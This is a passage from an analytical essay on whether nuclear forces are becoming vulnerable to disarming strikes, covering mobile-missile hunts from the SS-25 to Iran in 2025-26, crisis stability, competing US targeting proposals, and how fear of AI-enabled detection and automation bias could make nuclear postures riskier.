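The Soviet Union deployed the SS-25, an intercontinental missile on a road vehicle, in 1985. In July of that year, the Reagan administration ordered an urgent program to make such missiles targetable. According to a declassified history of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping agency, the standard was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of the force. If the Soviet Union had 100 launchers, an attack that met this standard would leave 25 to 50 of them. Such an attack would limit the damage from Soviet retaliation but fall far short of a disarming strike.

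The NSA contributed mainly by intercepting radio messages. An SS-25 launcher traveled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards, and any of them might radio the others or headquarters. Satellites alone could place a transmitter only within an area several kilometers across. But if analysts could read the messages, and had learned over the years which code name meant which forest clearing, a routine report could give them the exact location.

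There is little public evidence that this worked. The historian Matthew Aid says that the NSA intercepted messages from the rail-based SS-24 and the shorter-range SS-20, and Long and Green think the same methods would probably have worked against the SS-25. The NSA's own history has two pages on the effort, but censors blacked them out. The United States also funded a stealthy drone to watch the launchers continuously, then canceled it when the Cold War ended. The evidence of success is therefore much better for submarines than for mobile missiles, for which it mostly shows that the United States tried hard.

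### The Scud hunt of 1991

Skeptics usually cite the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from mobile launchers. The American-led coalition flew about 1,500 sorties against the launchers but could not confirm that it had destroyed any. Lieber and Press accept that the coalition had "enormous difficulty", but argue in the Belfer Center brief that the United States could now approach the same task with better and more varied sensors.

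Long and Green think the Scud hunt is a poor guide for other reasons too. Before the war, the coalition had barely studied the Scud force and had not identified its launch sites or hiding places. Iraq sent orders by landline or courier, which left few radio signals to intercept. A Scud weighs less than half as much as an SS-25, so it is easier to move and hide. The coalition's aircraft carried conventional bombs, which have to land much closer to a launcher than a nuclear warhead does. Commanders took few risks because the Scuds were inaccurate and could not reach the United States.

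The lack of preparation is probably the best of these reasons. The point about nuclear warheads is weaker, because an attacker who knows only roughly where a launcher is may need dozens of warheads to destroy it, as Fetter and Sankaran estimated. A nuclear-armed state could also copy Iraq and keep its launchers off the radio. Long and Green reply that this would tie the launchers to landlines or meeting places and slow any order to retaliate. A government could avoid the delay by letting crews fire on their own authority, but few leaders would want to.

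Long and Green also describe surveillance tools the United States has built since 1991. The RQ-170, a stealthy drone, has flown over Iran and Pakistan undetected, although one crashed in Iran in 2011. Another system, first used in Iraq, locates a telephone in real time by combining signals intercepted on the ground, in the air and from space. They expect such tools to work best against countries with limited air defenses.

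### Iran's launchers in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear program and the missile launchers Iran would use to retaliate. Iran fired 150 missiles in its first two waves, but only tens in the next ones. According to CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*, Israel claims to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of the force, and to have prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. In a *Foreign Affairs* article summarized by Hvylya, the analysts Grajewski and Panda estimate that Iran lost about half of its roughly 400 launchers. By these estimates, about 200 to 240 launchers survived.

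Israel had prepared for years and had smuggled attack drones into Iran, and it controlled the air. Iran kept many launchers in underground bases but could not protect them when they came out. As FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) explains, Israeli aircraft could hit both the launchers and the tunnel entrances, trapping other missiles inside. Because trapping missiles also reduces the size of salvoes, Iran's smaller salvoes do not show how many launchers Israel destroyed.

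The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, and bombed Iran for nearly 40 days before a ceasefire on April 8. Early claims about launchers were too high or too loosely worded. By March 9, according to The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* (2026), Israel was claiming to have destroyed more than 300. Its count at the end of the campaign, which appears in Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. officials say Iran retains significant military capability despite heavy losses*, was lower:

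| Iran's launchers, by Israel's count | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed | about 230 | 49% |
| Trapped behind bombed tunnel entrances | about 100 | 21% |
| Neither destroyed nor trapped | about 140 | 30% |
| Total before the war | 470 | 100% |

This breakdown helps to explain why American and Israeli estimates differed. In early April, CNN reported an American intelligence estimate that about half the launchers were intact, a count that may have included buried ones. Israeli officials said that only 20 to 25 percent were operational, and The Soufan Center (2026) suggested that the two governments were using different criteria. If trapped launchers count as survivors, Israel's numbers also leave about half the force. FDD's *Evaluating the Damage to Iran’s Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026), from a hawkish Washington think tank, estimated that Iran had lost about half its launchers.

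Iran soon began digging out its tunnels. If it had possessed nuclear weapons, trapping a launcher underground might only have delayed retaliation, unless the attackers kept striking the same entrances.

The number of missiles is even less certain. A month into the war, Stewart, Ali and colleagues (2026) reported for Reuters that the United States could confirm the destruction of only about a third of Iran's missiles, and that another third were probably damaged, destroyed or buried. War on the Rocks' *Strike, Counterstrike, Repeat* (2026) reports that renewed fighting had effectively ended the truce by June. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* reports that in November, American officials estimated that Iran still had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles. Even the lower figure is more than half of the estimated pre-war stockpile, though it may include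 new missiles, since Iran could reportedly build about 50 a month.

Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of Iran's military, said such estimates can be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information". That is a serious problem for a disarming strike, because an attacker that does not know how many weapons exist cannot know whether it has found them all.

The hunters could also find Iranian launchers when they fired. The Irish Times describes how satellites detected the heat of a launch and passed the location to drones and aircraft. The crew had to hide a launcher up to 20 meters long before the drones and aircraft arrived. The hunters would not get this help in time against a nuclear force, because a state that revealed a launcher by firing it would already have retaliated.

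Even so, the two campaigns weaken the lesson that many people drew from 1991. Conventional forces destroyed hundreds of mobile launchers, and Iran fired fewer missiles as a result, which is evidence for damage limitation. In June 2025 Iran fired about 500 missiles at Israel, which reported that only 31 struck populated areas. Israel could endure those hits because the warheads were conventional, but the same number of nuclear warheads would have devastated it. A nuclear attacker might do better than Israel, since it could strike every known base at once, and a small nuclear power might have far fewer launchers than Iran.

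Other countries can also learn from Iran's losses. KEI's *Tactical and Operational Lessons North Korea Is Learning From the Iran War* (2026) credits dispersed launchers and underground depots with preventing the complete destruction of Iran's missile force. 38 North's *Eight Lessons for North Korea's Nuclear and Missile Forces* (2026) expects North Korea to respond with more launchers, more decoys and possibly many small bunkers in place of a few large ones.

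### Russia's bombers

In June 2025 Ukraine attacked part of Russia's nuclear force. After 18 months of planning, its security service hid small drones in cargo trucks and launched them at Russian air bases. CSIS reports that the drones hit 40 aircraft, including Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers. It also cites expert estimates that Ukraine may have damaged or destroyed up to 70 percent of Russia's operational strategic bombers. The percentage would be lower if it included the many Russian bombers that were not fit to fly.

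The bombers were parked unprotected at known bases, so Ukraine had to get its drones close but did not have to search for its targets. The attack supports Lieber and Press's view that conventional weapons can threaten nuclear forces, and Pimpale's argument that those forces are most exposed in peacetime. It is not evidence about launchers or submarines that have already gone into hiding.

### Crises between unequal nuclear powers

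A state that could carry out a disarming strike may still decide against it. Ludvik notes that strong states have considered attacking small nuclear powers, whose arsenals were never certain to survive, but have never carried out a disarming strike against them. He attributes this mainly to conventional deterrence, the threat of damage from the weaker state's non-nuclear forces, and partly to alliances, norms and geography. The campaigns against Iran are not an exception, because Iran had no nuclear weapons.

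Ludvik also found that would-be attackers strongly preferred conventional weapons. More accurate conventional weapons could therefore remove one reason not to attack. He expects the other restraints to matter more as arsenals become easier to destroy, but he leaves open how the new technology will affect them.

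## Whether vulnerability makes nuclear war more likely

The danger of a nuclear force becoming easier to destroy depends partly on how many surviving weapons it takes to deter an attack. In 1959 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told President Eisenhower that eight bombs would put an end to the United Kingdom. Craig and Amadae (2021) recall the remark in *The myth of the nuclear revolution*, a review of Lieber and Press's 2020 book of the same name. Lieber and Press's model of a strike on 200 silos also leaves eight missiles. In *The End of MAD?* (2025), the political scientist Charles Glaser argues that tens or low hundreds of weapons could destroy a society, so only the absolute number of surviving weapons matters. An attacker that destroyed 90 percent of 500 warheads would still face 50.

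Supporters of damage limitation disagree, because they see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. In a 2026 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said that most academics take Glaser's side, while American policy has long favored damage limitation. Winter-Levy thinks technology cannot settle the dispute, because what counts as unacceptable damage is a political judgment.

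Lieber and Press argue that a state needs a nuclear force that no conceivable disarming strike could destroy, according to Paul Avey's summary of their book in *Just Like Yesterday?* (2023). A smaller force may deter in peacetime, when attacking it looks far too risky. But once a war has begun, the enemy has a reason to remove the nuclear threat and, if the force is vulnerable, a chance to do so.

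China long accepted a much lower standard. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) modeled strikes on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010. He found that Chinese retaliation was "far from assured" and concluded that China needed very little to feel it could deter an attack. China's experience suggests that doubtful retaliation can be enough to deter an attack in peacetime. Lieber and Press accept this point, and China's experience does not test their claim about war.

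### A calculated strike on China

*Is the Hunt Back On?*, an analysis for CSIS, uses Wu's model to estimate how much of China's nuclear force would survive an American strike in 2025 and in 2035. Its figures for the accuracy of American submarine warheads and the strength of Chinese silos come from earlier studies. It estimates that no missile in a silo would survive in 2025, and that two or three would survive in 2035 even if China kept nuclear-armed intercontinental missiles in all 350 of the silos it is building.

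The model assumes that China would send its mobile launchers to underground sites in a crisis, which would give American sensors several chances to detect them. The detection probabilities come from Wu's study. The 2035 force includes every brigade that China now has or is developing, each with a full set of launchers. Few launchers would survive a surprise attack in peacetime. If the force were on high alert, at most 22 would survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads. That figure also assumes that American sensors keep improving and that China estimates cautiously how many of its warheads will work.

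Thirty 425-kiloton warheads could devastate American cities, but advocates of missile defense want future systems to stop attacks of about this size. If a defense had a 90 percent chance of stopping each warhead, independently of the others, three would get through on average, and the chance of stopping all thirty would be about 4 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of stopping all thirty, the defense would need a better than 99.6 percent chance of stopping each one.

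The silo result holds only if China does not launch its missiles on warning of an attack. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, notes in *Optimal Deterrence*, a report for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the Pentagon thinks China is well on the way to being able to launch on warning. The mobile-launcher result depends on the detection probabilities, which Fetter, Sankaran and MacDonald dispute. Good disguises would leave China with more than 22 launchers.

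The CSIS author says it would be dangerous for the United States to try to exploit this advantage, mainly because it would have to keep half its deployed arsenal in reserve against Russia. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, allowed 1,550 deployed warheads, so half would be 775. Aiming two warheads at each of China's new silos would use 700, leaving 75 for everything else. Conventional cruise missiles could not make up the shortfall, because they lack the range to reach silos deep inside China and the United States might already have used many of them in the war. The United States also could not count on controlling the air, which it would need to do to keep aircraft waiting over an area until a launcher appeared.

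Some critics argue that a U.S. first strike would probably fail or leave the United States exposed to Russia. Others think the ability to launch one is dangerous even if Washington never intends to use it.

### How fear could start a war

Take a government that believes there is a probability p that its rival is about to attack. If it waits and the attack comes, it suffers damage W. If it strikes first, it suffers retaliation F. Striking first gives the lower expected damage when

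$$p > \frac{F}{W}$$

If both sides have secure forces, a country would suffer about as much damage by striking first as by waiting and being attacked, so its government would have to be almost certain that an attack was coming to justify striking first. If striking first would reduce the damage by 80 percent, believing that an attack was 20 percent likely would be enough. This calculation leaves out a leader's other reasons for not starting a nuclear war, but it shows how vulnerability weakens crisis stability. Glaser reports that Cold War analysts reached a similar conclusion. They thought all-out nuclear war was most likely to begin when one country believed the other was preparing a large attack and struck first to protect itself.

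The weaker side usually has too few weapons to protect itself by destroying the enemy's. Acton thinks Russia might conceivably try this, but that China currently could not. He thinks either country would more likely use a few nuclear weapons to frighten the United States into ending the war or stopping whatever seemed to threaten that country's forces.

A frightened state could also take less drastic steps. It could disperse its launchers, but the United States might read this as preparation for an attack. Dispersal would also pressure American leaders to act quickly, since launchers are much harder to find once they leave their bases. The state could let officers fire on their own authority if its leaders were killed, which would increase the risk of an unauthorized launch. Or it could plan to launch on warning, leaving its leaders only minutes to decide whether an alarm was real.

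*Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter* (Preble and Ruiz, 2026) points out that Lieber and Press acknowledged as early as 2006, in a reply to critics, that a country afraid of an American first strike might act rashly.

History is fairly reassuring about whether the stronger side would attack. Craig and Amadae note that the United States made major concessions to avoid war in the Berlin and Cuban crises, despite its massive nuclear superiority. It had also declined to attack the Soviet Union while it was the only country with nuclear weapons. History is less reassuring about leaders' control over the weapons. Preble and Ruiz studied four crises and write that in at least one of them a single person's judgment prevented nuclear use, and that no head of state could have controlled the outcome. Delegating launch authority would leave more people to make such judgments.

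Avey is more hopeful. He argues that fear of unintended escalation gives nuclear-armed states a powerful reason not to fight each other. This is a reason to expect fewer wars, but it offers little protection once a war has started.

### The case for keeping counterforce

Lieber and Press's strongest argument for counterforce concerns a war in which deterrence has already failed. If North Korea used a nuclear weapon during a war on the Korean Peninsula, the United States might use conventional and low-yield nuclear weapons to destroy the rest of North Korea's arsenal, and each warhead destroyed could save a city. In their 2023 paper, they say that threatening to do this is probably the best way to deter nuclear attacks by regional adversaries. If the United States could retaliate only against cities, it would have poor options after a limited attack that spared American and allied cities.

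American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* describes Lieber and Press as "doubling down" seventeen years after their first articles. They argued that new conventional wars had increased the threat of coercive nuclear escalation, in which a country uses nuclear weapons, or threatens to, to make an enemy back down.

Acton doubts that the United States could disarm even North Korea. He says Lieber and Press assume that North Korea would operate its missiles badly. A launcher could shelter under a bridge, in a tunnel or beneath camouflage, then move when no satellite or drone was overhead. American information on launcher locations would quickly go out of date.

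His broader objection is that counterforce could cause more deaths overall by making nuclear war more likely. If it halved the deaths in a nuclear war but more than doubled the chance of one, the expected number of deaths would rise. Nobody can measure either effect well. A study group convened by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory supports counterforce but conceded that counterforce would probably not spare the United States from unacceptable destruction. The group still saw moral value in saving some lives "even amidst catastrophe".

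Acton's objection is more persuasive for Russia and China than for North Korea. Even a very successful strike on a large arsenal could leave enough weapons to destroy American society, while a strike on North Korea might leave it few or none. But North Korea would know this in advance, so it would have a reason to use its weapons early in a war, before it lost them.

Lieber and Press also argue that conventional modernization will produce counterforce capabilities anyway. Acton's proposals partly answer this, because they cover how the United States uses its forces as well as what it builds. In a crisis or conventional war, it could keep reconnaissance aircraft away from areas where Chinese and Russian mobile missiles patrol. It could also stop trailing missile submarines in their home waters and avoid attacking communications that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. He admits that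 each step would make a conventional war harder to fight, and he wants military planners with access to classified information to weigh that drawback.

### Does nuclear stalemate end competition?

Glaser argues that rich, technologically advanced countries can keep survivable arsenals even in an intense arms race. They can build many warheads, hide submarines and overwhelm missile defenses, so a rival that spends heavily on counterforce will still be vulnerable to retaliation. If he is right, competition between such countries creates the dangers of counterforce with little of the benefit.

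Glaser wrote this to introduce a special issue of the *Journal of Strategic Studies* on whether new technology had changed the answer. He concluded that American prospects for damage limitation were "poor and declining". The issue includes Fetter and Sankaran's article and Stefanick's study of submarines, and also covers mobile missiles, missile defense, command and control, and China's views. Glaser's conclusion therefore summarizes this research and should not count as additional evidence for it. His conclusion concerns major powers, so it leaves open whether the United States could disarm North Korea.

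In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), Lieber and Press used the Cold War as evidence against the older theory, defended by Glaser, that two countries have little reason to compete if each can retaliate after a nuclear attack. The superpowers kept competing for decades, and Lieber and Press infer that their leaders had good strategic reasons for doing so.

Craig and Amadae accept the book's technical claims for the sake of argument but dispute this inference, because states can follow a mistaken policy for decades. The United States refused to recognize communist China for thirty years and fought for a decade in Vietnam, and officials defended both policies as strategically necessary. The reviewers also accuse Lieber and Press of treating military planners and political leaders as one actor, when presidents made concessions to avoid the nuclear war that planners were preparing to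 win.

Craig and Amadae also dispute the book's account of why American policy moved toward fighting and winning a nuclear war in the 1970s. Lieber and Press explain American nuclear policy mainly by technology and the size of the Soviet arsenal, while Craig and Amadae say the change was a political choice unrelated to the nuclear balance.

These are good reasons not to assume that a long-lived policy is rational, but they do not show that this one was irrational. Craig and Amadae themselves say it would be very difficult to prove that the arms industry and its political allies were responsible. Avey finds the strategic explanations compelling, but argues that some nuclear-armed states face less pressure to compete than others, and that competition will be milder where the pressure is modest. He also points out that Lieber and Press accept the older theory's most important prediction, that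 major war between nuclear-armed states is unlikely.

### Facing Russia and China together

China's growing arsenal gives the disagreement practical importance. In 2023, Lieber and Press described a problem that strategists call the "third man in". If Russia attacked the United States, American leaders might hesitate to retaliate with most of their surviving weapons, because that would leave them exposed to China. The problem is worse because the United States plans to retaliate only against military targets, many of them hardened, so hundreds of its weapons would have to survive each attack.

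The quickest solution would be to load one or two thousand reserve warheads onto existing missiles and other delivery systems. Lieber and Press expected Russia and China to respond with more weapons of their own, so they proposed instead that the United States threaten to answer a massive attack on its homeland by striking the attacker's cities with about a hundred warheads. An arsenal of about a thousand might be enough to guarantee that a hundred survived. The United States would have warheads left to deter the third country and would keep its counterforce weapons for adversaries such as North Korea.

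Acton agrees with Lieber and Press about what drives the arms race. If the United States must have enough warheads to target Chinese and Russian nuclear weapons, it needs more whenever either country adds to its arsenal, and the new American weapons then threaten both rivals. This also makes a treaty with equal limits almost impossible, because the United States would need to match China and Russia combined. Acton wants the United States to stop targeting nuclear forces altogether.

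| | Lieber and Press (2023) | Acton |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation for a massive attack on the United States | Enemy cities | Conventional forces and war-supporting industry |
| Counterforce against Russia and China | Keep existing weapons and improve them gradually, without matching every new target | Stop |
| Counterforce against North Korea | Keep | Stop |
| Larger American arsenal | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |

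The choice of targets would make less difference to civilians than the table suggests. Acton expects an all-out attack on conventional forces and industry to destroy the enemy as a functioning state. Lieber and Press say that the current policy would also kill millions, since many military targets are in cities.

The two proposals differ more in how they would affect a crisis. Under Lieber and Press's proposal, Russia and China would still face weapons designed to destroy their nuclear forces. Acton's could reassure them, but only if they believed American promises, and the United States would still have accurate missiles that it could aim at silos again. Acton accepts that they would doubt those promises at first and hopes that years without a buildup would persuade them.

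Preble and Ruiz, writing for the Stimson Center, argue against nuclear superiority, the idea that a better arsenal lets a state force its rivals to back down. They think the United States needs only enough survivable weapons to retaliate. They found that leaders in the Cuban Missile Crisis and the other cases they studied saw superiority as irrelevant at best. This evidence is about bargaining and does not settle whether counterforce could save lives in a war.

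They also say that by 2020 Lieber and Press had moved from observing American primacy to arguing that nuclear advantages serve American interests. The 2023 paper only partly fits that account, because it defends counterforce but its main recommendation would let the United States avoid a buildup against Russia and China. Lieber and Press do not appear to have replied publicly to Glaser, Acton or the Stimson report in 2025 or 2026.

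### Riskier postures in response to AI

Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) argue in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay, that a state might adopt a more dangerous posture because it fears a technology that does not yet work. They expect second-strike forces to survive advances in AI, because a first strike would require near certainty and defenders have many cheap countermeasures. But a state that believed AI could find its missiles might build more warheads or order its launchers to drive faster, which would make accidents more likely. It might also let crews fire without orders so that the crews could send fewer radio signals. Winter-Levy and Lalwani worry most about states with fewer resources and less experience of managing nuclear weapons, such as India and Pakistan.

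In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy said that a dangerous period could begin if AI improved faster than rivals could adapt. Rivals would notice thousands of new underwater sensors or a large missile defense system, and would have years to respond. They might not notice software that got more out of intelligence the United States was already collecting.

Even with secrecy, an attacker would still have doubts, because it could not test the whole system against a real enemy. Lalwani asked whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. Lalwani also expects armed forces to take much longer to adopt a breakthrough than researchers take to make one. Pimpale is less confident that such obstacles would prevent a first strike, and thinks a large lead in AI could make one realistic by the mid-2030s.

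Winter-Levy and Lalwani made an exception for a sudden leap in capabilities, which they thought might follow if AI took over AI research. This has since become harder to dismiss. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association cites a July 2026 warning by leading technologists that they "could be close to automating AI research". He also worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgment. In a crisis, a rushed leader might accept a confident but mistaken estimate that the enemy's weapons were exposed, or that an attack was coming.
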